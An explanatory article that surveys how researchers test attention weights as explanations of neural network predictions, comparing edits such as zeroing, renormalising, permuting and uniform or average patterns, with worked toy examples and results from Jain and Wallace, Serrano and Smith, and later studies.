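# Testing attention-based explanations by editing attention: how the choice of edit shapes the result

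## What is claimed when attention is offered as an explanation?

Attention is an operation in neural networks that combines information from many positions of an input, such as the words of a sentence, by taking a weighted average of vectors. It came into wide use with machine translation in the mid-2010s and is now the central operation of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The weights are never negative and always sum to 1, so they look like each word's share of a fixed total. Many researchers have shaded each word by its weight and offered the resulting heatmap as an explanation of the model's output.

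*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gives a typical example. A classifier gives a film review a score of 0.01, where 0 means negative and 1 means positive, and the heatmap highlights "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". A reader might conclude that the model called the review negative because it attended to "waste". This is a reliance claim, which says that a model produced an output because it attended to particular positions. Researchers test such claims by editing the attention weights and checking the effect on the output. They shuffle the weights, make them equal, delete some, or search for very different weights that leave the output unchanged. Different edits can give opposite answers about the same model, partly because people mean different things when they call attention an explanation.

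### From scores to an output

Most of the classifiers in the 2019 experiments placed attention, in the simplest case a single layer, on top of a recurrent encoder. The encoder, often a BiLSTM, processes the text word by word in both directions and produces one vector $h_t$ for each position $t$. The remaining computation takes four steps, shown here with invented numbers for the text "a dull film".

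1. A small learned function compares each $h_t$ with a query vector $q$ (in question answering, a representation of the question) and returns an attention score. One common form is $s_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q)$, where $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned. Say the scores are 0, 2 and 1.
2. The softmax function turns scores into attention weights: $\alpha_t = e^{s_t} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. The weights come out at 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24.
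3. The layer multiplies each position's value vector by its weight and adds up the results. In these models $h_t$ itself serves as the value vector, so the sum is $c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. If each value vector were a single number, say 0, −3 and +1, the sum would be about −1.75.
4. An output layer converts $c$ into probabilities. The logistic function maps −1.75 to a probability of 0.15 for "positive".

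The softmax makes the weights sum to one, so raising the weight on "dull" means lowering another. A weight is exactly zero only if its score is minus infinity.

In a transformer, each position has a query vector, a key vector that queries are compared with, and a value vector. With these stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d$ the length of a query vector, one attention head computes $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$. A layer runs several heads in parallel and joins their outputs, and the next layer does the same to vectors that already contain information from other positions. The base version of BERT, an encoder that many interpretability studies use, has 144 heads, which produce about 484,000 attention weights for a sentence of 58 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*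 (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) lists LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small language model, as having 28 layers with 24 query heads each. Anyone who shows a single heatmap for such a model has chosen a head, a layer and a query position, or averaged over them.

The effect of an edit also depends on the model's depth. In the single-layer classifier, editing the attention weights changes only the weighted sum and the output. In a transformer, an edit in layer 3 changes the vectors that layer 4 uses to compute its attention scores, so attention in the later layers also changes unless the experimenter freezes it.

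### Four things a heatmap may mean

A person who offers the film-review heatmap as an explanation may have any of four claims in mind.

The simplest claim is that the word "waste" mattered, meaning that the model would have given a different score without it. This is a claim about the input, so researchers can check it without editing attention, by removing the word and rerunning the model (the leave-one-out test). They also use gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's vector.

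Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, examine a more modest claim. An attention layer weights the vectors it receives from the encoder, and the claim is only that a vector with a larger weight affects the output more than one with a smaller weight. They describe this as the lowest standard attention might have to meet, since it ignores whatever the encoder did to the words. A model could easily meet it even if readers could learn nothing reliable about the words from its heatmap.

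Another claim is counterfactual, that the output would have differed if attention had differed. For the same review, Jain and Wallace find a different set of weights, which highlights "was" and still gives a score of 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible. One could reply that "waste" still mattered, because two positions may carry the same evidence, and Jain and Wallace grant that attention might supply a sufficient reason without supplying every reason. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, go further and argue that people use attention as an explanation of a prediction, which need not be the only one.

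The last claim is that the model needs learned attention to do the task well, which concerns the task as a whole rather than a particular review. Wiegreffe and Pinter check it by training an otherwise identical model with uniform attention, which puts equal weight on every position. If accuracy holds up, they see no point in using the learned weights as explanations. This is a sensible way to screen datasets, but it cannot settle a reliance claim about one output, because a trained model may depend heavily on weights that a differently trained model does not need.

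### Why an encoded position is not the word above it

A heatmap shows each position's weight over the word at that position, but the weight multiplies a vector that the encoder built from many words. In the toy example, an encoder that has just processed "dull" can put much of the information about that word into the vector at "film". Some of the weight shown over "film" is then really weight on "dull".

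Jain and Wallace suspected this cause when they compared attention weights with gradients using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. On a set of newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the mean τ for the BiLSTM was between 0.08 and 0.13. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the mean rose to about 0.65. They acknowledge that gradients are not the truth about importance, but a gap this large between two encoders on the same data is hard to attribute to a noisy measure.

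*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) measured the mixing more directly. It scored how evenly each encoded position's sensitivity is spread over the input words, from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (every word has equal influence). BiLSTMs with ordinary softmax attention averaged 0.71 on long film reviews and 0.93 on short review sentences. Transformers ranged from 0.48 to 0.76 across three datasets. Attention also correlated notably better with the importance of encoded positions than with the importance of input words, as one would expect if the attention layer works on mixtures of input words.

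The mixing increases with depth. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to estimate how much of each BERT vector traces back to the token at its own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token contributed more than the position's own token in 30% of cases. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) addressed the same problem with two methods for tracing attention weights back through the layers to the input. Both methods are approximations, but they agreed better than raw weights did with the effects of removing tokens.

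Brunner and colleagues, however, could still recover 93% of tokens from BERT's last-layer vectors with a learned linear map, so a position does not lose its word. Their test was lenient, because the map only had to pick the right token from those in the same sentence, and a faint trace of the token is enough for that. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard decoder language models, under mild assumptions about architecture and training, different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last position. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that gave the same vector. A single position can therefore carry enough information to identify the entire text before it. The model may not use all of this information, and the proof does not measure how much any word affects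 the output. But the result does mean that a weight on one position cannot be read as a weight on one word alone.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately represent how the model reached its output. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of how the model made the prediction.

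Human judgement cannot decide whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Nor does it help to show that users make better decisions with one. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking heatmaps, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. (They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, on the ground that any explanation simplifies and so will fail somewhere.)

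"Waste" is a plausible reason for a bad review, but whether it is a faithful one depends on parts of the computation that the attention weights leave out. A weight measures how much of a value vector enters the sum, but not what the vector contains or what later layers do with the result. In the toy example, the word "a" has a value of 0, so it would contribute nothing even with a weight of 0.9.

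A stable attention map does not guarantee that attention explains a model's behaviour. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), a study of systems that detect fake speech, compares attention with the effect of interventions under two test conditions. In one, the two agreed, with a correlation of 0.62 (p = 0.03). In the other, the correlation was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which gives no ground for calling the attention faithful, and removing the branch that drew the attention lowered the error rate. The attention maps were numerically stable in both conditions, so inspecting them would not have revealed the difference. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of work on transformers, reports that the field moved from visualising attention to intervening on it because attention weights alone provide only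 correlational evidence.

### How to measure a change

Once someone has edited the weights, the result depends on what counts as a change in the output. Four measures recur.

| Measure | What it is | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation distance (TVD) | Half the summed absolute difference between two output distributions | 0.70/0.30 becomes 0.60/0.40: TVD = 0.10 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) | A symmetric measure of how far two distributions differ, from 0 to 0.693 | 0.9/0.1 against 0.1/0.9: JSD = 0.368 |
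| Decision flip | The most probable class changes | "Positive" falls from 0.51 to 0.49 in a two-class task: a flip |
| Logit difference | The raw output score (logit) of one answer minus that of a rival | Paris 12 and Rome 9 become 10 and 9: the difference falls from 3 to 1 |

For distributions $p$ and $q$ with midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$, the JSD is $\tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m)$, where $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) = \sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/m_i)$. The 2019 papers use it to compare different things. Jain and Wallace, like Wiegreffe and Pinter, use it to measure the distance between two sets of attention weights and use TVD for outputs. Serrano and Smith use the JSD for outputs. A high JSD therefore means a drastic edit to the attention weights in the first two papers and a drastic effect on the output in the third.

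How large an edit's effect appears can depend on the measure. The flip in the table has a TVD of 0.02, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.60 has a TVD of 0.39 but does not change the predicted class. When a model is confident, changes in probability can also hide an edit's effect on the logits. If an edit lowers the logit difference of a two-class model from 6 to 4, the probability of the favoured class falls from 0.998 to 0.982, which looks like no effect. Lowering the difference from 1 to −1, also a drop of 2, takes the probability from 0.73 to 0.27.

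*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends the logit difference for experiments that copy internal states from one run of a model into another, partly because probability can miss components that suppress the right answer. But the logit difference compares only two answers, so it does not detect an edit that makes "London" the top answer and leaves the gap between "Paris" and "Rome" unchanged.

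### What an edit takes for granted

Suppose someone deletes the weight on "dull" in the toy example. The probability of "positive" rises from 0.15 to 0.56 if the other two weights are left as they are, and to 0.68 if they are renormalised (rescaled so that they again sum to 1). Both edits are ways of testing what the model would have predicted if it had not attended to "dull", but they rest on different ideas of what not attending means.

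Serrano and Smith chose to renormalise because the summed vector would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training, and the model's response might not represent its normal behaviour. Researchers call such an internal state off-distribution. Renormalising avoids the shrinkage but spreads the deleted share over the remaining positions, so the test no longer changes only one thing. Wiegreffe and Pinter have a more basic objection, which applies to any weights set by hand. The model computes its weights with parts that were trained together with the rest, and in their view detaching those parts degrades the model under test.

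Such assumptions can change results. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts to locate where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They either added random noise to key tokens or replaced those tokens with similar ones ("The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower"). Noise gave a peak two to five times as high as replacement did. They suspect that noise puts the model off-distribution, but they call their evidence tentative.

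Dangal and Shakya's language-model experiment supports a weaker claim than the one they draw from it. They added a bonus to the attention scores of function words (articles, prepositions and punctuation) in every head and layer. Attention to those words rose by 16–24%, yet predictions did not change in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, showed preliminary signs of harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B, and changed in both directions in OPT-1.3B. They conclude that function words contribute through what their hidden states compute and not through the attention they receive. But in LLaMA-3.2-1B the mean weight rose only from 0.0112 to 0.0139, a small absolute increase. They confirmed the rise at a distance of five tokens but report the null effects at 40 to 90, and the LLaMA runs used two random seeds each. A bonus applied to every head could also help in some heads and hurt in others. Their conclusion therefore requires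 assuming that the uniform bonus resembles something the model would do by itself.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this dependence into its definition of faithfulness. Under that definition, an explanation is faithful only relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. It must predict the effects of those interventions within the tolerance, and the model's training must have covered the altered states that the interventions produce. Few training runs include shuffled or adversarially chosen attention weights, so most of the experiments on attention would fail the second condition, regardless of their results.

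## In what ways can attention be edited, and how far do the answers differ?

Whether to renormalise is one of many choices that can change the result of a test. To compare the common edits, take a classifier that reads four tokens and chooses between a positive and a negative label. Its output layer is linear, so each token's value vector reduces to one number, $v_t$, the amount the token would add to the logit if it held all the attention. The numbers are 4, 4, 0 and −2, and the attention weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The logit is

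$$z = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t = 2.8 + 0.4 + 0 - 0.2 = 3.0,$$

which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.953 for "positive". Tokens 1 and 2 offer the same evidence, token 3 offers none, and token 4 counts against the label.

In the table below, $\alpha'_t$ and $s'_t$ are the weights and scores after an edit. All the edits leave the value vectors and the output layer unchanged. Edits to a single position $i$ target token 1. Token 3 stands in for an attention sink, a position that receives much attention regardless of its meaning. The average pattern is 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and the pattern from another input is 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 (both invented).

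| Edit | Formula | What else stays fixed | What would the output be if... | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeroing | $\alpha'_i = 0$ | All other weights | position $i$ had added nothing, with nothing in its place? | 0.550 |
| Zeroing with renormalisation | $\alpha'_i = 0$; $\alpha'_t = \alpha_t/(1-\alpha_i)$ for the rest | The total, and the ratios among the other weights | the other positions had shared all the attention? | 0.661 |
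| Masking the score | $s'_i = -\infty$ before the softmax | The other scores | position $i$ had been unavailable? | 0.661 |
| Permuting | $\alpha'_t = \alpha_{\pi(t)}$, where $\pi$ reorders the positions | The set of weights | the same weights had fallen on other positions? | 0.953, 0.646 or 0.354 |
| Uniform weights | $\alpha'_t = 1/n$ for $n$ positions | The total | the model had preferred no position? | 0.818 |
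| Dataset average | $\alpha'_t = \bar{\alpha}_t$, the mean over many inputs | The typical pattern | attention had not adapted to this text? | 0.881 |
| Moving weight to a sink $k$ | $\alpha'_i = 0$; $\alpha'_k = \alpha_k + \alpha_i$ | The total, and all weights except two | the attention had gone to the sink? | 0.550 |
| Biasing scores | $s'_t = s_t + b_t$ | Ratios among positions with the same bias | the model had favoured some positions more, or less? | 0.813 for $b_1 = -2$ |
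| Importing weights | $\alpha'_t = \alpha_t(x')$, from another input $x'$ | A pattern the model really produced | the model had attended as it did to $x'$? | 0.731 |

Depending on the edit, an experimenter could report that the prediction flipped, weakened or stayed the same, and each report would be accurate.

### Deleting a weight

Plain zeroing removes the 2.8 that token 1 added to the logit, leaving 0.2. The remaining weights sum to only 0.3, so the other tokens contribute 0.3 times what they would if they shared all the attention. Renormalising divides by 0.3, which raises the logit to 0.667. This difference in scale accounts for the whole gap between the two probabilities, 0.550 with plain zeroing and 0.661 with renormalising.

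Masking the score gives the same answer as zeroing with renormalisation because, within one layer, it is the same edit. Setting $s_i$ to minus infinity makes $e^{s_i}$ zero, so the term drops out of the softmax's denominator:

$$\alpha'_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{j \neq i} e^{s_j}} = \frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_i} \quad \text{for } t \neq i.$$

*Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) relies on this equivalence to write its masks outside the softmax, although its code applies them inside. The equivalence holds only with a softmax. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) lists several replacements for softmax, including sigmoid attention, where each weight depends only on its own score. Masking a score in sigmoid attention sets its weight to zero without changing the others, which is the same as plain zeroing.

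A bias on the scores is a softer version of the same edit. Adding $b$ to one score multiplies that position's weight by $e^b$ before renormalisation. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) uses this to simplify a method that steers a language model towards highlighted text, since scaling the other weights down by a factor and renormalising is the same as adding the factor's logarithm to their scores. In the example, a bias of −2 on token 1 gives a probability of 0.813, a bias of −5 gives 0.672, and more negative biases approach the 0.661 of a full mask. *Mask2Cause* (2026), which is about finding causes in time series, notes that a renormalised gate on the weights is equivalent to a logarithmic bias on the scores, so a comparison between them tests nothing, whereas a gate without renormalisation is a different edit.

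A bias of a given size can move attention a lot or a little, depending on how much weight the biased positions already hold. If they together hold a share $m$ of the weight, the bias multiplies each of their weights by $e^b/(1+(e^b-1)m)$. A bias of 2 on token 4 alone raises its weight from 0.10 to 0.45. The same bias on tokens 1 and 2, which together already hold 0.8, raises token 1's weight by only 21%. This may help explain why attention rose so little when Dangal and Shakya biased all function words at once, even though their largest bias was also 2.

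How much renormalising changes the result depends on the values of the tokens that remain. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, derive the exact change in the attention layer's output. Let $M$ be the total weight the experimenter keeps, $\mu_S$ the weighted mean of the kept values and $\mu_T$ the weighted mean of the deleted ones. The output loses

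$$(1-M)\,\mu_T \ \text{ without renormalisation, and } \ (1-M)(\mu_T-\mu_S) \ \text{ with it.}$$

In the example, zeroing token 1 lowers the logit by $0.7 \times 4 = 2.8$, while zeroing and renormalising lowers it by $0.7 \times (4 - 0.667) = 2.33$. Renormalising makes the change smaller when the kept and deleted values are alike, but it can also make it larger. If the other three tokens all had a value of −2, zeroing token 1 would lower the logit from 2.2 to −0.6, and renormalising would lower it further to −2.

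The result of plain zeroing also depends on where the values lie relative to zero. Mudarisov and his co-authors point out that adding a constant to every value changes the error from deletion but not the error from renormalised deletion. Suppose a second classifier has values of 14, 14, 10 and 8 and then subtracts 10 from the logit. Its output matches the original's for every set of attention weights that sums to 1. Yet zeroing token 1 now gives a logit of −6.8 and a probability of 0.001, compared with 0.550 for the original classifier. With renormalisation, both classifiers give 0.661. Plain zeroing has the advantage of changing only one weight, but it can give very different results for two models that behave identically whenever the weights sum to 1.

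The difference also appears in trained models. Mudarisov and colleagues took nine language models, kept only the $N$ largest attention weights at every head, layer and query position, and looked for the smallest $N$ that held the average loss within a chosen tolerance. Renormalising the kept weights could reduce that number substantially, though the reduction varied with the model and the tolerance. Without renormalisation, a count of how many tokens a model "uses" therefore partly reflects how many weights are needed to restore their sum.

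Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, compared the two deletions on one token of π0.5, a robot-control model that turns images and an instruction into a sequence of 50 actions. The token marks the beginning of the input and resembles a sink, because it draws much attention and has a small value vector. Setting the value vector to zero, which has the same effect on the weighted sum as zeroing the weight without renormalising, moved the planned actions by a median of 0.238 (a root-mean-square difference in normalised units). Masking the token's score moved them by 0.036. The unedited model succeeded in 107 of 250 attempts at simulated household tasks, compared with 140 after zeroing and 116 after masking. Only the increase after zeroing was clearly larger than chance.

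Zeroing produced a gain of 13.2 percentage points in the first run and 6.0 in the second. One would expect the opposite from a token with a small value, since zeroing it should remove little, while masking it scales up everything else. Zheng and colleagues leave the mechanism open and claim the gain only for this one set of trained parameters.

### Where the freed weight goes

Permuting keeps the same set of weights, so the result depends on which token receives the 0.7. If the 0.7 stays on token 1 or moves to token 2, the logit is 3.0, because the two tokens carry the same evidence. If it moves to token 3, which supports neither label, the probability falls to 0.646. If it moves to token 4, which supports the other label, the probability falls to 0.354 and the prediction flips. Half of all random shuffles would therefore leave the output unchanged. Averaging over shuffles combines outcomes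 with different causes, and the average depends on how many tokens repeat the evidence.

Redundancy also makes it easy to find very different weights that preserve the output. The weights 0, 0.75, 0.25 and 0 remove all attention from token 1 and still give a logit of $0.75 \times 4 = 3.0$. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence from the original weights is about 0.43, out of a possible 0.693. Many other choices would work, because only two equations constrain the four weights, which must sum to 1 and satisfy $4\alpha_1 + 4\alpha_2 - 2\alpha_4 = 3$. But the same model lost most of its confidence when token 1's weight was set to zero and nothing replaced it. These results are compatible because the model's output came from evidence at token 1 that was also available at token 2.

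Moving the weight to token 3 gives 0.550, the same as plain zeroing, because token 3 has a value of 0. In general the two edits differ by $\alpha_i v_k$, the deleted weight times the sink's value. Moving weight to a sink with a small value therefore removes a contribution without inflating the others, and the weights still sum to 1. The π0.5 result suggests that not every sink will work, since removing a small value there changed the actions considerably.

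*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) uses an edit of this kind, allowing attention only to the first token and the current one, aiming to keep the model in a reasonable range of states. The paper acknowledges that the edit is equivalent to knocking out (masking) every other token. The name can mislead, however, because the mask renormalises attention over the two remaining tokens. If token 3 is the sink and token 4 the current position, masking gives each a weight of 0.5, and the probability is 0.269. Moving the weight of tokens 1 and 2 to the sink, and leaving token 4 at 0.1, gives a probability of 0.450 instead.

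### Replacing the whole pattern

Uniform weights lower the probability only to 0.818 because tokens 1 and 2 still hold half the attention between them. The edit removes the differences in weight between tokens but keeps every token's content in the sum. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) applies this edit to Geneformer, a transformer for gene-activity data, setting weights to $1/n$ and leaving the value vectors intact. It also applies a harsher edit separately, zeroing the output of entire heads.

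Replacing attention with its average over a dataset is milder still, since it keeps whatever the model does on most inputs and removes only the adjustment to the current one. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) divides the output of an attention head in the same way, into a mean over reference data and a deviation from that mean. Zeroing the head removes both parts, while substituting the mean removes only the deviation. A model that still performs well with an average pattern may therefore still need attention that favours particular positions, provided the same positions work for most texts.

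*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) replaced the attention in several pretrained transformers of the time with constant average patterns. Performance on six tasks fell by an average of only 8% relative to the baseline, and replacing half the attention patterns reduced it little or not at all. The drop was larger in better-performing models, so the 8% figure may not hold for stronger systems.

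Later work differs on whether the choice between uniform and average patterns matters. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports the same result from both, but Zheng and colleagues found that the outcome for π0.5 depended on the choice. They changed only the weights among the 50 action positions, in all 18 layers, and kept the total weight each query gave to those positions. They compared four edits. The first imposed an average profile, estimated on other tasks, in which a weight depends only on the distance between two positions. The second shuffled that profile across distances, the third permuted the positions it pointed to, and the fourth used uniform weights.

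| Attention among action positions | Successes in 150 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 58 |
| Average profile by distance | 64 |
| Profile shuffled across distances | 5 |
| Positions permuted | 6 |
| Uniform | 6 |

Together, the two edits suggest that on these tasks the model needs attention weights arranged by distance but does not need to recompute the arrangement for every input. A researcher who used only the average profile might conclude that the model hardly needs its computed weights, while one who used only uniform weights might conclude that it cannot work without them. The average profile is, however, specific to the tasks. On two tasks not used in any of the estimates, it cut successes from 23 to 14 and from 34 to 21, out of 50 each.

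Replacing the attention weights with weights the model produced for another input avoids an artificial pattern. The two inputs must line up position by position, and the result depends on which other input is chosen. If the imported weights are high on a token that carries contrary evidence, the output changes for a reason that has little to do with the original attention.

Zheng and colleagues ran into this problem with the reverse edit, in which they kept the attention weights but replaced value vectors with ones from another observation of the same task, rescaled to match the lengths of the originals. Replacing the values at two early action positions lowered success by 28.4 percentage points. Replacing them at the first and last positions lowered success by 3.2 to 7.2 points, depending on which observation supplied the vectors, while masking or zeroing those two positions raised success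 slightly, possibly by chance. They caution that a drop after replacement does not prove that the original value carried useful information, because a mismatched value can itself do harm. The same caution applies to imported weights.

### The rest of the protocol

In a transformer, a perturbation protocol (the full procedure for a test) must specify which heads to edit as well as the formula for the new weights. If only one head is edited, the others can still supply the same information, so a small effect may reflect redundancy between heads, just as it may reflect redundancy between tokens. Editing every head at once doesn't show which one mattered. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* made attention uniform both ways and found the same trend, though it was generally weaker for single heads. The paper preferred the full edit for comparing models because the number of heads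 of interest differed between them.

Edits to the same head can also differ in where the code intervenes. Heads have separate outputs only until a layer's output projection mixes them, so an edit after that point may not isolate the intended head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two implementations of the same head ablation (switching off a head) that act at different points in the transformer block. One came from existing code that nobody had audited. The heads' estimated effects were almost uncorrelated between the two implementations ($r = 0.057$), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

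Switching off a head also requires a replacement for its output. Zero is the simplest, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) argues that there is no reason to treat zero as a neutral state for the model. Its alternatives include the mean over reference inputs, the head's output on a contrasting input, and the constant that raises the model's loss least. These options resemble setting attention weights to zero, replacing them with averages, or importing them, and they differ in meaning in the same ways.

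The experimenter must also choose how many layers to edit. Serrano and Smith edited only the last attention layer of their classifiers, where a change can reach the output only through the classification layer. If only one early layer of a deep transformer is edited, later layers can still receive the same information by another route. Editing every layer blocks that route but may put the model in states far from any that occurred in training. The choice of query positions matters too, because a position that can no longer attend to a word may still receive the word's information through an intermediate position.

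After an edit, the later layers can run as usual or keep the attention weights they computed before it. Running them as usual measures the total effect, which includes any compensation by those layers. Freezing the weights comes closer to isolating the direct effect, though it combines vectors and weights that never occurred together. Mudarisov and colleagues recomputed everything, including which weights counted as the largest at each layer.

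Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a shortcut that needs much less computation to judge which steps in a model's written reasoning influenced later ones. They masked a step's tokens in one transformer block, left all keys and values unchanged, and in most cases skipped the remaining blocks. To score the resulting ranking of steps, they deleted the top-ranked steps from the text and measured how far the probability of a later step fell. Across four models, the better version of the shortcut scored 35% to 51% as high as a ranking made by deleting steps and fully rerunning the model. The gap is large, but part of it comes from the scoring, which itself deletes text and so favours the ranking made by deletion. The shortcut also combined several simplifications, so we cannot tell from this comparison which one lowered the score.

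Edits also differ in whether the model is retrained with the edit in place. An edit made only at inference tests how a particular trained model behaves when its attention is altered. Retraining tests whether the task requires learned attention, as in Wiegreffe and Pinter's comparison with a model trained on uniform attention.

The choice of measure also matters, because some measures cannot show an effect. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, GPT-2 small, an early language model, answered none of the 200 arithmetic problems correctly, so no edit could lower its accuracy. The log-probability of the right answer could still fall, and switching off individual heads changed it substantially.

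## Why can very different attention weights give the same prediction?

Two tokens in the four-token classifier carried the same evidence, so attention could move from one to the other without changing the output. Jain and Wallace looked for the same effect in trained models. To test the counterfactual claim that different attention would have given a different output, they shuffled the attention weights and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged.

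### The permutation test and the adversarial search

The experiments covered ten datasets, from single sentences to hospital records of about 2,000 words.

| Dataset | Task | Average length (tokens) | BiLSTM test score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | Is a sentence from a film review positive? | 19 | 0.81 |
| IMDB | Is a whole film review positive? | 179 | 0.88 |
| ADR Tweets | Does a tweet report a bad reaction to a drug? | 20 | 0.61 |
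| 20 Newsgroups | Is a post about hockey or baseball? | 115 | 0.94 |
| AG News | Is an article about world news or business? | 36 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | Does a hospital discharge summary have the code for diabetes? | 1,858 | 0.79 |
| Anemia | Is a patient's anaemia chronic or acute? | 2,188 | 0.92 |
| CNN | Which name is missing from a statement about an article? | 761 | 0.64 |
| bAbI 1, 2 and 3 | What follows from one, two or three facts in a short story? | 8, 67 and 421 | 1.0, 0.48 and 0.62 |
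| SNLI | Does one sentence entail or contradict another, or neither? | 14 | 0.78 |

The scores are F1 for the first seven tasks, accuracy for CNN and bAbI, and micro-F1 for SNLI. Jain and Wallace found that the "average" encoder, which processes each word separately, did about as well as the BiLSTM on classification but much worse on question answering. They also tried a convolutional encoder and two ways of computing attention scores, with broadly similar results.

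For the permutation test, they ran the encoder once on each test text and kept its vectors fixed. They then shuffled the attention weights 100 times, passed each new weighted sum through the output layer, and measured the total variation distance (TVD) between the new output and the original. For each text, they took the median of the 100 distances. The film review about a waste of time, which the model scored at 0.01, had a median TVD of only 0.006. Many other texts also had small medians, even when one word had a large share of the attention weight.

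But when the score is this close to zero, a change of 0.006 moves the logit from about −4.6 to −4.1 or −5.5. The median also doesn't reflect the size of the changes above it, so up to half of the shuffles could have had a much stronger effect.

The adversarial search is more targeted. For each text with original weights $\hat\alpha$ and output $\hat y$, it looks for $k$ alternative sets of weights that

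$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \hat\alpha) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y^{(i)}, \hat y) \le \epsilon.$$

The first sum pushes the alternatives away from the original weights, and the second pushes them away from each other. The tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small differences spread over many possible answers can add up. In practice, Jain and Wallace replaced the hard limit with a penalty equal to 500 times the average amount by which the alternatives exceeded the tolerance. The plus sign before the penalty in their published formula must be a misprint, because adding the penalty to the objective would reward violations. After the search, they ignored any alternative outside the tolerance and recorded the largest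 Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) among the rest.

For many texts, this divergence came close to its maximum of 0.69, meaning that the alternative weights were almost as different from the originals as possible. Yet the output barely changed, by 0.001 to 0.006 in the examples that Jain and Wallace print. In one of them, a story from the first bAbI task, John and Sandra each travel to the garden. The question is where Sandra is, and the text contains the answer twice. Very different weights were somewhat harder to find when the original attention was concentrated on one word, but this tendency was weak.

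The diabetes records were an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a great deal, and the search could not find very different weights that gave the same prediction. When the model predicted no diabetes, the search found such weights easily. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words are very reliable signs of the disease, and that the prediction changes sharply if the model does not attend to them. They also report that attention did better on these tests in the averaging models.

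Jain and Wallace also compared attention with gradients, a separate test that does not edit the attention. They found only weak agreement in the BiLSTMs, with a mean Kendall's τ of at most 0.47 for any dataset or class. The choice of correlation measure may partly explain this. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, argue that the ranking of many unimportant words adds noise to Kendall's τ. Using Pearson's correlation and their own LSTM, they found a mean of 0.72 on the newsgroup posts, where Jain and Wallace had found a mean τ of about 0.1.

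### A prediction fixes very few numbers

The search succeeds so often largely because a prediction puts few constraints on the weights. As in the four-token example, each position's vector in a binary classifier reduces to one number, $u_t = \theta \cdot h_t$, where $\theta$ holds the output layer's parameters. The weights then have to satisfy only two equations, $\sum_t \alpha_t = 1$ and $\sum_t \alpha_t u_t = z$, where $z$ is the original logit. An average IMDB review has 179 weights, so they can change in 177 independent directions without changing the prediction, and even a 19-word sentence leaves 17 such directions.

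A simple construction shows how far the weights can move, which counting directions does not. If one word's $u_t$ lies above the logit and another's lies below it, some way of splitting all the attention between them reproduces the logit exactly. For example, if the logit is −2, a word at −5 and a word at +1 reproduce it with half of the attention each. If neither word had much attention originally, the JSD will be close to its maximum. A long review almost always contains such a pair.

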